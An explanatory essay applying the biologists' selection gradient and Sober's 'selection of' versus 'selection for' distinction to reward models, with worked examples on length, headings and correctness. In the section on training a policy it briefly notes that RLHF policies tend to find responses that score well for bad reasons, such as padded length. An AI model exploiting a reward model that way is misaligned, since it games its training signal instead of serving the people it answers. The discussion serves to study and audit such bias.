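# Separating directly rewarded behaviours from merely correlated ones in preference models

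## Reward models and the difference between being rewarded and being correlated with reward

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Some researchers call it a preference model because it learns from choices between responses. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because people cannot rate every response that a language model produces during training. The reward model supplies the ratings instead, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. The result of training therefore depends on which features raise the score. A feature is any measurable property of a response, such as its length, number of headings or correctness. Some features raise the score themselves, while others merely tend to appear in the same responses as features that do.

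Length is the best-known case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three collections of preference data. Longer answers scored higher in all three, with an average correlation between length and score of 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The models may reward length itself, in which case padding an answer would raise its score. It could also be that longer answers tend to have more headings and more correct content, and the models reward those. Either explanation is consistent with the correlation, but penalising length would remove a flaw in the first case and might remove correct content in the second.

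### How a reward model gets its scores

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT on comparisons of this kind. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores R, it gives the probability that an annotator picks y₁:

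P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)] = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected.

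Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding five points to every response to one prompt changes no probabilities because, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, a term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. The comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a separate shift for each prompt, so a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high shifts, length will correlate with score across the whole dataset even if it makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues avoided this by computing their correlations among answers to the same prompt.

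The formula also puts all annotators on one scale. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) treat Bradley–Terry as the two-option case of the logit, a more general model of choice that economists also use. They object that it collapses everyone's preferences into one universal utility. If half the annotators like headings and the other half dislike them just as much, the fitted score will give headings no weight, even though every annotator cares about them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also study a model in which a person's liking for one response can be linked to their liking for another. They proved that no number of choices between pairs can reveal those links, but choices among three options can.

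### Training a policy against the scores

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left unchecked, it tends to find responses that score well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy π then maximises the average, over prompts and its own responses, of

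R(x, y) − τ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the known solution to this problem:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

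Each response's new probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by the exponential of score/τ and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The shift for each prompt cancels here too, since it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

The size of τ matters a lot. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 12 at τ = 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, and by about 2.3 at τ = 0.12, their stronger penalty. Real training only approximates this solution, but τ still had a clear effect in their experiments. On WebGPT, a dataset of open-ended questions, answers averaged 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training, 230 after standard training and 120 after training with the stronger penalty.

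The solution reweights whole responses. If a long answer with headings scores well because it is correct, length and headings become more common along with the correct content.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training the policy directly on the comparisons. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for models with public weights. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's, so the ambiguity about length remains.

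### Preference, score and behaviour

The sentence "RLHF rewards length" can mean that annotators preferred longer answers, that the reward model's score responds to length, or that the trained policy will write more. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Singhal and colleagues measured something relevant to each of them on the same three datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred answer was the longer one | Correlation of length with score | Mean length before and after training |
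|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens |

WebGPT's comparisons favour longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length and its policy's answers grew the most. Stack answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit. Singhal and colleagues trace the mismatch between the data and the scores to what the reward models learned. The models were close to undecided on most comparisons, and when they predicted confidently they mostly chose the longer answer, including in many cases where that was wrong.

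These were seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the numbers are dated. The word "annotators" fits only the WebGPT data, where people labelled the answers. The Stack preferences come from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and the RLCD pairs come from a language model that researchers prompted to write better and worse replies. More importantly, none of the columns isolates length as a cause, so the 55.7% might only reflect that longer answers had more content.

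A response can also score highly without being one that a trained model is likely to write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score one-token responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The smallest of the ten gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder". The tokens that fine-tuned language models made most probable were common openers such as "The" and "A", though Christian and colleagues add that a different wording of the prompt might have narrowed the gap. Such a gap is unsurprising because the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the score's effect by the starting model's probability. A response that the starting model almost never writes can therefore score very well and still remain rare.

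### Selection of and selection for

Evolutionary biology has the same ambiguity, and the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced terms for it in 1984. He restates them in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008). There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason.

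His illustration is a toy containing several discs with holes in them, large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. The balls are red if large, yellow if medium-sized and green if small. When the toy is shaken, the green balls end up at the bottom. There was selection of green balls and of small balls, since they are the same balls, but there was selection only for being small. The holes let a ball through because of its size, so a small red ball would have dropped just as far.

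In these terms, the finding that longer responses have higher average scores shows selection of length. Whether there is selection for length depends on whether making a response longer, and changing nothing else, raises its score. The correlation and the causal effect can even have opposite signs. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) mentions genes with one useful and one harmful effect, where selection for the useful effect makes both more common. Similarly, a feature might slightly lower a response's reward each time it appears and still be more frequent among high-scoring responses, because it tends to occur with features that are rewarded.

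### Traits that never come apart

In the toy, colour and size always go together. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor used cases like this to attack the theory of natural selection, first in the essay "Against Darwinism" and then in the book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If every animal in a population has both traits or neither, the pumpers and the thumpers are the same animals, so they have the same number of offspring. A complete record of which animals lived and died would not show which trait helped them survive.

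If two features always occur together in a dataset, we cannot tell from the scores which one a reward model should reward. Suppose every long response has headings, no short response does, and the long ones score two points higher. Write L = 1 for a long response and H = 1 for one with headings, with 0 otherwise. Then rewards of 2L, 2H, L + H and 5L − 3H all fit the data perfectly. A million more responses of the same kind would not help. The selection gradient, a regression method from biology, can separate features that partly overlap, but it would not help here because it needs at least some responses in which the two features differ.

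Fodor's conclusion from this is disputed. Sober reads him and Piattelli-Palmarini as holding that it is never true that selection favoured one of two inseparable traits and not the other. In replies written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, the two call it preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, and they accept that scientists can find out which one does. They argue instead that natural selection has no mind and responds only to correlations, so Darwin's theory cannot explain how it would favour the cause over the trait that accompanies it. Sober answers that "selection for" names a causal relation, and causal relations do not depend on a mind noticing them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that if "selected for" just means "causes fitness", it cannot explain why such a trait spread.

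That last dispute is about what evolutionary theory explains, and we can study a reward model without settling it. Both sides agree on the method, which is to separate factors that normally occur together and see what each one does. Someone who gets tipsy on scotch with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking the scotch neat and then the ice water alone. A biologist can, at least in principle, muffle the sound of a heart while it keeps pumping, and geneticists disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. To test a reward model in the same way, we can remove the headings from a long answer, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and score it again.

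This test shows more about what affects the score than about what the annotators preferred. If length and headings always vary together in the comparisons, the comparisons do not determine which of them the network comes to rely on. The trained network still reacts to each in some definite way, and removing the headings will show how it reacts to them. Finding out which feature the annotators cared about would require new human comparisons of responses in which length and headings vary separately.

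### Text nobody would write

This kind of test is hard to carry out in biology. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviews forty years of attempts to measure selection in the wild and repeatedly discusses the difficulty of establishing causes. Suppose male birds with longer tails win more mates. The tails may attract females, or males in good condition may both grow long tails and win mates for other reasons. In 1982, Malte Andersson cut and glued the tails of wild male long-tailed widowbirds and showed that longer tails did bring more matings. But biologists cannot easily alter the size of a beak or a body, so for those traits they have to rely on studies of how the trait works and on careful natural history. They can also measure reproductive success only in organisms that exist.

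A reward model can score any text. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete response, which meant about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The vocabularies include fragments of words and computer code, emoji and several kinds of blank space, and few people would give most of these as an answer. Similarly, if a dataset contains no long answers without headings, a researcher can quickly write some and score them.

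However, a score for very strange text may reveal little about how the model treats ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models with similar training, even from the same developer, ranked the tokens quite differently, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Text is also harder to edit cleanly than a tail. Deleting a heading can remove information. Lengthening an answer adds words that either contribute something or make the answer more repetitive, so a second feature changes along with length.

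## From covariance with reward to the selection gradient

When a trait is hard to alter, a biologist can still compare existing animals and use regression to hold their other traits fixed. Lande and Arnold (1983) worked out the standard way of doing this in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. Before then, as Svensson recounts, field biologists usually estimated selection on one trait at a time. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had complained in 1979 that their colleagues split organisms into separate traits and made up an adaptive story for each one, and Lande and Arnold offered measurement as the remedy.

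Their method needs only a table with one row per individual, listing its traits and how well it did. It needs no genetics, because they treated selection, which happens within a generation, separately from inheritance, which determines how much of the change reaches the next one. The method therefore carries over to text, where each row lists a response's features and its reward-model score.

### The selection differential

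The first quantity, the selection differential, comes from livestock breeding. *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* (Rogers, 2023) starts with a farmer who breeds only from animals whose trait value is above some threshold. The selection differential is the mean trait value of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole herd. Natural selection seldom involves a threshold, so biologists need a version for cases where some animals reproduce more than others.

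Let z be a trait and W an animal's fitness, for example its number of surviving offspring. Dividing W by the population's mean fitness gives relative fitness, w, which averages 1. The mean of the trait after selection is then E(wz), the average in which each animal counts in proportion to its success, and the selection differential is

s = E(wz) − E(z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) = Cov(w, z)

The second step changes nothing because E(w) = 1. Biologists call the result the Robertson–Price identity, after work by Alan Robertson in 1966 and George Price in the early 1970s.

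Four hypothetical birds have tails of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring, respectively. Their mean tail length is 25 cm. Weighted by number of offspring, the mean is (0 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 1 × 30 + 2 × 40)/4 = 32.5 cm, so s = 7.5 cm. The covariance of tail length with number of offspring is also 7.5.

The statistician Charles Geyer is unimpressed by the covariance. Geyer (2015), in *Stat 8931 (Aster Models) Lecture Slides Deck 5*, calls it a red herring, since it appears only because relative fitness averages 1, and what matters is the difference between a weighted and an unweighted mean. That is fair for birds. With a reward model, though, the covariance is the convenient form, because anyone with a table of features and scores can compute it before any training has taken place. (The weighted mean comes back once training starts, with the ideal policy's multiplier exp(R/τ)/Z(x)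 in the place of relative fitness.)

Neither form shows why the long-tailed birds did better. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe the choice biologists face between using covariances with fitness and using selection gradients. Covariances with fitness cannot distinguish selection on a trait from selection on traits correlated with it. Selection gradients can, but only among the traits that were measured.

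### The selection gradient

To get the gradient, Lande and Arnold predict relative fitness from all the measured traits at once:

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ + error

Least squares picks the values of α and the βs that make the average squared error as small as possible. At that point the error has zero covariance with every trait, because otherwise a small change to that trait's coefficient would improve the fit. The covariance of w with a trait must therefore come entirely from the β terms:

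sᵢ = Pᵢ₁β₁ + Pᵢ₂β₂ + … + Pᵢₙβₙ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the covariance of traits i and j. There is one such equation per trait, and together they say s = Pβ, where P is the table of all the variances and covariances. Solving them gives the selection gradient:

β = P⁻¹s

Each entry of β is a partial regression coefficient. It gives the change in predicted fitness when one trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay constant.

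The equation for sᵢ also splits each selection differential into direct and indirect selection. The term Pᵢᵢβᵢ, the trait's variance times its own coefficient, is direct selection. The remaining terms are indirect selection, which acts on the trait through its covariances with other traits.

With two traits, each with variance 1, and a correlation of r between them, the solution is short enough to read:

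β₁ = (s₁ − r s₂)/(1 − r²)

The numerator is the first trait's covariance with fitness minus the part that the second trait accounts for. The denominator is the share of the first trait's variation that the second does not predict. When r = 1, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The two traits are then interchangeable, and any β₁ and β₂ that add up to s₁ fit equally well. This happens in the dataset where every long response has headings and no short one does.

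None of this requires fitness to be a linear function of the traits, or the traits to follow a particular distribution. Geyer's proof requires only that the averages in the formulas exist. The method therefore works even on a binary outcome such as survival, which is what Lande and Arnold had.

### Bugs after a storm, and lambs in winter

Arnold collected 94 pentatomid bugs (shield-shaped insects) on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, and 39 of them were alive. Holsinger (2017) reproduces the analysis in *Selection on multiple characters*. The figures below are in standard deviations of each trait. The scutellum is the plate on the insect's back.

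| Trait | Selection differential s | Selection gradient β (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.19 |
| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

The thorax row is striking because the gradient is large and positive even though survivors had thoraxes of nearly average size, if anything slightly small. Someone looking at s alone would have ruled out the trait. Since 41% of the bugs survived, a coefficient of 0.58 means that a thorax one standard deviation larger, with the other three measurements equal, was associated with a survival chance about 24 percentage points higher.

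The trait correlations explain the discrepancy, because bugs with big thoraxes tended to have long wings and long-winged bugs tended to die. The thorax's direct term is +0.58. The thorax's correlation with wing length is 0.71, so the wing contributes 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53. The scutellum adds 0.59 × −0.17 = −0.10 and the head 0.72 × −0.03 = −0.02. The total is −0.07, which agrees with the reported −0.06 apart from rounding.

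The scutellum shows the opposite pattern. Its differential of −0.28 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but its gradient is not, so most of its apparent disadvantage may also result from its correlation with the wings.

Michael Morrissey, who teaches these methods, has a cleaner case of each kind. Morrissey (2020), in *Analysis of multivariate phenotypic selection*, regresses the survival of lambs of the Soay breed on three measurements, first one at a time and then together:

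| Trait | Slope on its own | Slope with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass (kg) | 0.082 ± 0.014 | 0.087 ± 0.029 |
| Hind leg (mm) | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.004 ± 0.007 |
| Horn (mm) | 0.000 ± 0.002 | −0.004 ± 0.001 |

The apparent clear advantage of long legs almost disappears when the regression includes body mass. Longer horns are a disadvantage, although horn length at first appears irrelevant. Direct selection on horn length, which has a variance of 468, is 468 × −0.0043 = −2.01 mm. Indirect selection through mass and leg length is 22 × 0.087 + 85 × 0.004 = +2.25 mm. The two nearly cancel, so the mean horn length of the survivors hardly changed.

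The lamb data also show why units matter. Per millimetre, the coefficients for legs and horns are the same size. But horn length varies much more from lamb to lamb, and per standard deviation the coefficients are 0.040 for legs, −0.094 for horns and 0.190 for mass. Similarly, the reward per extra heading and the reward per extra token can be compared only after each is multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature.

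Researchers disagree about how far these coefficients support causal claims. Lande and Arnold described them as a general solution to measuring the forces that act directly on each trait. Geyer accuses them of coming close to saying that correlation is causation, though he grants that they were careful not to say it outright. He also accepts that when traits vary together, β is the best that can be done with such data. That seems the right view here, since "held fixed" refers to a comparison between bugs that happened to have similar wings, and no one experimentally altered the thorax.

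### Length, headings and correctness

The same arithmetic applies to responses. Suppose a researcher measures the length, number of headings and correctness of many responses and rescales each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Unknown to the researcher, the reward model's score is

R = 0 × length + 0.5 × headings + 1.0 × correctness

Length has no effect. But long answers tend to have more headings and to be somewhat more correct, so the feature covariance matrix P is

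| | Length | Headings | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the true weights gives the covariances with reward, s = Pβ:

- length: 1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.60
- headings: 0.6 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.60
- correctness: 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.05

By this measure, length is rewarded as much as headings. Half of its 0.60 covariance with the score comes from headings and half from correctness. The variance of the score is 0.5 × 0.60 + 1.0 × 1.05 = 1.35, so the correlation between length and score is 0.60/√1.35, or about 0.52. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 for their Stack reward model. A correlation of that size can therefore arise even if a reward model gives length no weight, although this does not show that theirs gave it none.

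The researcher sees only P and s and wants the weights back. The determinant of P is 0.576, and its inverse is the following table divided by 0.576:

| | Length | Headings | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.99 | −0.57 | −0.24 |
| Headings | −0.57 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Correctness | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Now β = P⁻¹s gives

- length: (0.99 × 0.60 − 0.57 × 0.60 − 0.24 × 1.05)/0.576 = (0.594 − 0.342 − 0.252)/0.576 = 0
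- headings: (−0.57 × 0.60 + 0.91 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 1.05)/0.576 = 0.288/0.576 = 0.5
- correctness: (−0.24 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 1.05)/0.576 = 0.576/0.576 = 1.0

These are the true weights. In the row for length, the two negative entries remove exactly what headings and correctness had contributed.

The covariances depend heavily on how the features correlate in the sampled answers. If headings were more common in short answers, with a correlation of −0.6 instead of 0.6, length's covariance with reward would be −0.30 + 0.30 = 0, even though the reward model and β would be unchanged. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether this model rewards length simply because they had collected different answers.

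Real samples give noisier results than this. Morrissey simulates 200 cases with two traits correlated at 0.5. Only the first trait affects the outcome, with a true slope of 0.5. Regressing the outcome on the second trait alone gives a slope of 0.27 (p = 0.0002), a result most researchers would publish. With both traits in the regression, the second trait's slope is −0.03 and the first's is 0.55.

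### What β means when the reward curves

The reward in that example was linear, so each slope was the same everywhere. A real reward model is a neural network, so its slopes can vary from one answer to another. Adding a first heading to a plain answer might raise the reward while adding a tenth lowers it, and then there is no single "weight on headings" to recover.

Lande and Arnold found that β still has a meaning if the traits have a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. It then equals the average slope of the fitness surface, with each point on the surface counting according to how common it is:

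βᵢ = E(∂w/∂zᵢ)

For one trait the proof takes a line. A normal density p with mean μ and variance σ² has the derivative p′(z) = −(z − μ)p(z)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from the fitness function w to the density:

∫ w′(z)p(z)dz = −∫ w(z)p′(z)dz = (1/σ²) ∫ (z − μ)w(z)p(z)dz = Cov(w, z)/σ²

The last expression is the regression slope. The boundary term of the integration disappears because the density falls to zero in both tails. With several traits, P replaces σ² and the argument is otherwise unchanged. Statisticians know the result as Stein's lemma, and Geyer notes that Lande and Arnold found it independently.

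Arnold's website Phenotypic Evolution animates an example. Fitness follows a bell curve that peaks at 0 and has a width of 1, and the population is normally distributed with mean −0.5 and variance 1. Most individuals are to the left of the peak, where the slope is upward, and a minority are to the right. The average slope of relative fitness is 0.25. Selection moves the mean from −0.5 to −0.25, so s is also 0.25. The two are equal because the variance is 1.

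The average slope of a reward model's curved scoring function is useful because it measures how much the mean score would change if every response in the set had slightly more of this feature and the same amount of the others.

But the equality depends on the normal distribution, and it can fail badly when lengths are not normal. Suppose the score is R = 2z − z², where z is length standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The score rises to a peak at z = 1 and then falls. Its slope is 2 − 2z, so the average slope is 2 whatever the shape of the distribution. The regression coefficient is Cov(R, z) = 2 − E(z³). If lengths are normally distributed, E(z³) is 0 and the coefficient is 2. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a tail of very long ones, E(z³) is 2 and the coefficient is 0. The regression would then show no reward for length, although making every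 answer slightly longer would raise the mean score.

Researchers can correct non-normality in one feature by taking logarithms or by replacing its values with normal scores based on their ranks. Geyer points out that no such transformation makes several features jointly normal, and that nobody can check whether they are. He does not expect real data to be jointly normal, and a count of headings or a yes-or-no mark for correctness certainly isn't normal. So although β is always the best linear summary of the scores, interpreting it as an average slope is at best approximate.

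Morrissey describes a way to get the average slope without assuming normality. An analyst fits any suitable curve or surface that predicts fitness from the traits, then adds a small amount h to one trait in every row, keeping the other traits fixed. Dividing the change in the mean prediction by h and by mean fitness gives the average gradient for that trait. With reward scores, the division by mean fitness is unnecessary. The estimate depends on how accurate the fitted surface is, particularly in regions with few responses.

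### Squares, products and a factor of two

A straight-line fit cannot show that a reward has a peak, or that headings help long answers and hurt short ones. Lande and Arnold therefore added squares and products of the traits. For length L and headings H, both with mean 0, the equation is

R = α + β_L L + β_H H + ½γ_LL L² + ½γ_HH H² + γ_LH LH + error

γ_LL is positive if the score curves upward as length increases and negative if it curves downward. In the negative case, extra words add less and less to the score and may eventually lower it. The product term γ_LH is positive if headings add more to the score of long answers than to that of short ones. Under the same normality assumption, the γs are average curvatures, just as the βs are average slopes.

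The factors of ½ in the squared terms have caused a lot of trouble. They make γ_LL equal to the second derivative of ½γ_LL L². Standard regression software omits them and reports a coefficient q for L², so γ_LL = 2q. The product term has no ½, so its coefficient needs no doubling.

Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, reviewed the papers that reported such gradients in the journal *Evolution* from 2002 to 2007. Only one of the 33 stated that the quadratic coefficients had been doubled, so they contacted the researchers behind the other 32. They obtained firm answers for 32 papers, and 25 of these (78%) had not doubled the coefficients. Lande and Arnold had correctly doubled them in their 1983 analysis of Hermon Bumpus's house sparrow data, but did not mention doing so.

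The mistake leaves p-values unchanged, which is perhaps why so few people noticed it. It can still change the shape of the surface. In one example from Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues, the software returns −0.10 for each square and −0.15 for the product. If the two traits were length and headings, the fitted surface would be

−0.10L² − 0.10H² − 0.15LH

Along the line H = −L, answers are either long with few headings or short with many. The score there is −0.05L², which falls in both directions from the average answer, and the average answer is at a peak. Mistakenly using −0.10 as γ in the equation with the halves gives −0.05L² − 0.05H² − 0.15LH, which is +0.05L² along the same line. This incorrect surface is a saddle, and both kinds of unbalanced answer score above the average one.

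A second trap, which Geyer points out, is that subtracting the mean from a feature changes its linear coefficient when the regression includes squares and products. It makes no difference in a straight-line regression. Without centring, the coefficient on length is the slope at a length of zero, which no answer has. So a researcher should centre the features first and state which of the two equations the coefficients belong to.

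### From fitness to reward scores

Dividing fitness by its mean makes sense because fitness has a natural zero, which is leaving no offspring. Reward scores have no such zero, because the comparisons used to learn them fix the scores only up to a separate shift for each prompt. A batch of scores may average 0.01 or −3, and dividing by that mean would give a meaningless result.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score from the scores of its responses, do the same for every feature, and then compute P, s and β from the differences. For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 0, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. Regressing score on length across all four answers gives a slope of about 0.7 points per extra hundred words. But within each prompt the longer answer scores no higher, so the slope after subtracting the means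 is 0.

When a preference dataset has two responses per prompt, as many do, it is simpler to work with differences. Subtracting the pair's mean from the score and from each feature leaves one response at plus half the difference and the other at minus half. Regressing the difference in scores on the differences in features, with no intercept, therefore gives the same β.

Sometimes there are no scores to regress, only a record of which response an annotator picked. Logistic regression suits this case. It models the probability of choosing the first response as

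P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ)

where dᵢ is the first response's value of feature i minus the second's. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the network's score replaced by a weighted sum of named features. The coefficients describe the annotators' choices and not a reward model, unless the researcher has a reward model make the choices.

Logistic regression coefficients are in log-odds and are not fitted by least squares, so β = P⁻¹s does not apply exactly. A coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 1.65 for each one-unit increase in the feature. One unit therefore raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. Morrissey's procedure changes one feature slightly in every row and averages the resulting changes in predicted probability. This average is easier to compare with a linear regression on the same choices.

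If one reward model's scores are all twice another's, its coefficients will be twice as large, although both models rank every pair the same way. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation within prompts allows a fair comparison of which features matter most. But it also removes the scale of the scores, which matters in training because doubling the scores has exactly the same effect as halving τ.

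### Linear reliance

Research on reward models has arrived at the same formula under another name. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study methods that remove a single bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward model. To say what such a method removes, they first need a measure of how much the scores depend on each feature. Write φ for the list of a response's feature values. The linear reliance of R on those features is

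g = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φR]

where φφᵀ is the table of all products of two features, and the averages run over what Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. This is the set of responses on which someone examines the reward model.

If every feature has mean zero, the average product of two features is their covariance, so E[φφᵀ] is P. The average product of a feature and the score is also their covariance, so E[φR] is s. Then g = P⁻¹s, which is the selection gradient. Lamparth and colleagues require E[φφᵀ] to be invertible, which rules out duplicate features, and Lande and Arnold require the same of P.

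Without centring, the two can differ a lot. Suppose length φ has mean 3 and variance 1, and every response has score R = 5. Then E[φR] = 15 and E[φ²] = 3² + 1 = 10, so the linear reliance on length is 1.5, even though the score never changes. This happens because the formula has no intercept, so the length term has to fit the constant score. Subtracting 5 from every score reduces the reliance to 0 without changing any preferences.

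Lamparth and colleagues recognise this problem and give a second version, which subtracts each prompt's mean from the scores and the features. This is the within-prompt β of the previous section, and adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change it. They suggest computing both versions. If a feature's reliance is high in the first and low in the second, the high value probably comes from differences between prompts, which training does not act on. This is plausible for length, since hard questions tend to get long answers.

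They note that linear reliance, like every coefficient of this kind, depends on the feature list and the audit distribution as well as the reward model. A statement such as "this reward model's weight on length is 0.3" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the other features in the regression and the responses used.

β depends on the feature list because each coefficient controls only for the other features on the list. If the researcher in the three-feature example had not counted headings, the regression would have given length a positive coefficient. β also depends on which responses are used, because most rewards are not linear in the features. But if the score is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, as it was in that example, any set of responses with enough variation gives the same weights.

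With the curved reward R = 2z − z², by contrast, the coefficient depends on the mean length of the answers. Suppose three researchers each examine this reward using answers whose lengths are normally distributed with variance 1. The first has answers with a mean length of z = 0 and finds a coefficient of 2. The second has answers centred on the peak at z = 1 and finds 0. The third has answers with a mean of z = 2, finds −2, and might report that the model penalises length. All three have measured the same function correctly. If training starts from the first set and makes answers longer, the policy's responses move towards the second set, and the original coefficient no longer describes them.

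## Features that overlap or are measured badly

The examples so far assumed known covariances and perfect measurements. A real audit has a limited number of responses, and a person or a program has to judge how correct each one is. A regression can hardly separate the effects of two features that overlap heavily. If one feature is measured with error, some of its effect shows up in the coefficients of others.

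### Variance inflation

The usual measure of overlap is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It compares the sampling variance of a feature's coefficient with what that variance would be if the feature were uncorrelated with all the others. A VIF of 8, to take an example from Sztepanacz and Houle (2024), in *Regularized regression can improve estimates of multivariate selection*, means that the variance is eight times larger. If u is the share of a feature's variance that the other features cannot predict, then

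VIF = 1/u

When every feature has variance 1, a feature's VIF is also its diagonal entry in P⁻¹. In the example with length, headings and correctness, length's entry was 0.99/0.576, or 1.7. Raising the correlation between length and headings from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the determinant from 0.576 to 0.0545 and raises length's VIF to 0.99/0.0545, or 18.2. Length's standard error is proportional to the square root of its VIF, so it more than triples.

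Suppose the researcher has 400 responses, and properties other than these three features add scatter to the scores with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of length's coefficient is then 0.07 at the lower correlation and 0.21 at the higher one. At the higher correlation, the standard error for headings is 0.20, so a true weight of 0.5 could easily come out as 0.2 or 0.8. Matching the precision at the lower correlation would take more than ten times as many responses.

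The errors in the two coefficients also have a correlation of −0.97. In a sample where the length coefficient is too high by 0.2, the headings coefficient will usually be too low by nearly as much. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 0.05, so the researcher can be fairly sure that the sum is about 0.5, but not of how much each feature contributes.

Many researchers worry once a VIF reaches 10, although University of Virginia Library's *Addressing Multicollinearity* also lists recommended limits of 3 and 2. Sztepanacz and Houle are rightly sceptical of fixed limits, because a VIF doesn't account for sample size. With 40,000 responses, a VIF of 18 would leave a standard error of 0.02. A reward model can easily score that many responses, though judging whether they are all correct takes more work. Long lists of features are riskier. Half of the biological studies that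 Sztepanacz and Houle checked had a highest VIF below about 8.5, but in a study of up to 31 biomedical traits in humans it reached 1,944.

### Missed effects and inflated ones

Biologists have faced these problems too. Four years after Lande and Arnold's paper, Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987) warned in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* that multicollinearity and unmeasured influences on fitness could seriously complicate the results. They recommended experiments to find out what a trait causes.

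In *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, Hersch and Phillips (2004) examined 298 published selection differentials and found that most came from studies too small to reliably detect selection of the reported strength. Most studies in the review they drew on had fewer than 135 individuals. With a sample of 135, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.12 between trait and fitness only about 28% of the time. An estimate must be at least 0.17 to be statistically significant at that sample size, so significant results overstate the true correlation by at least 40%. Hersch and Phillips recommend samples of at least several hundred.

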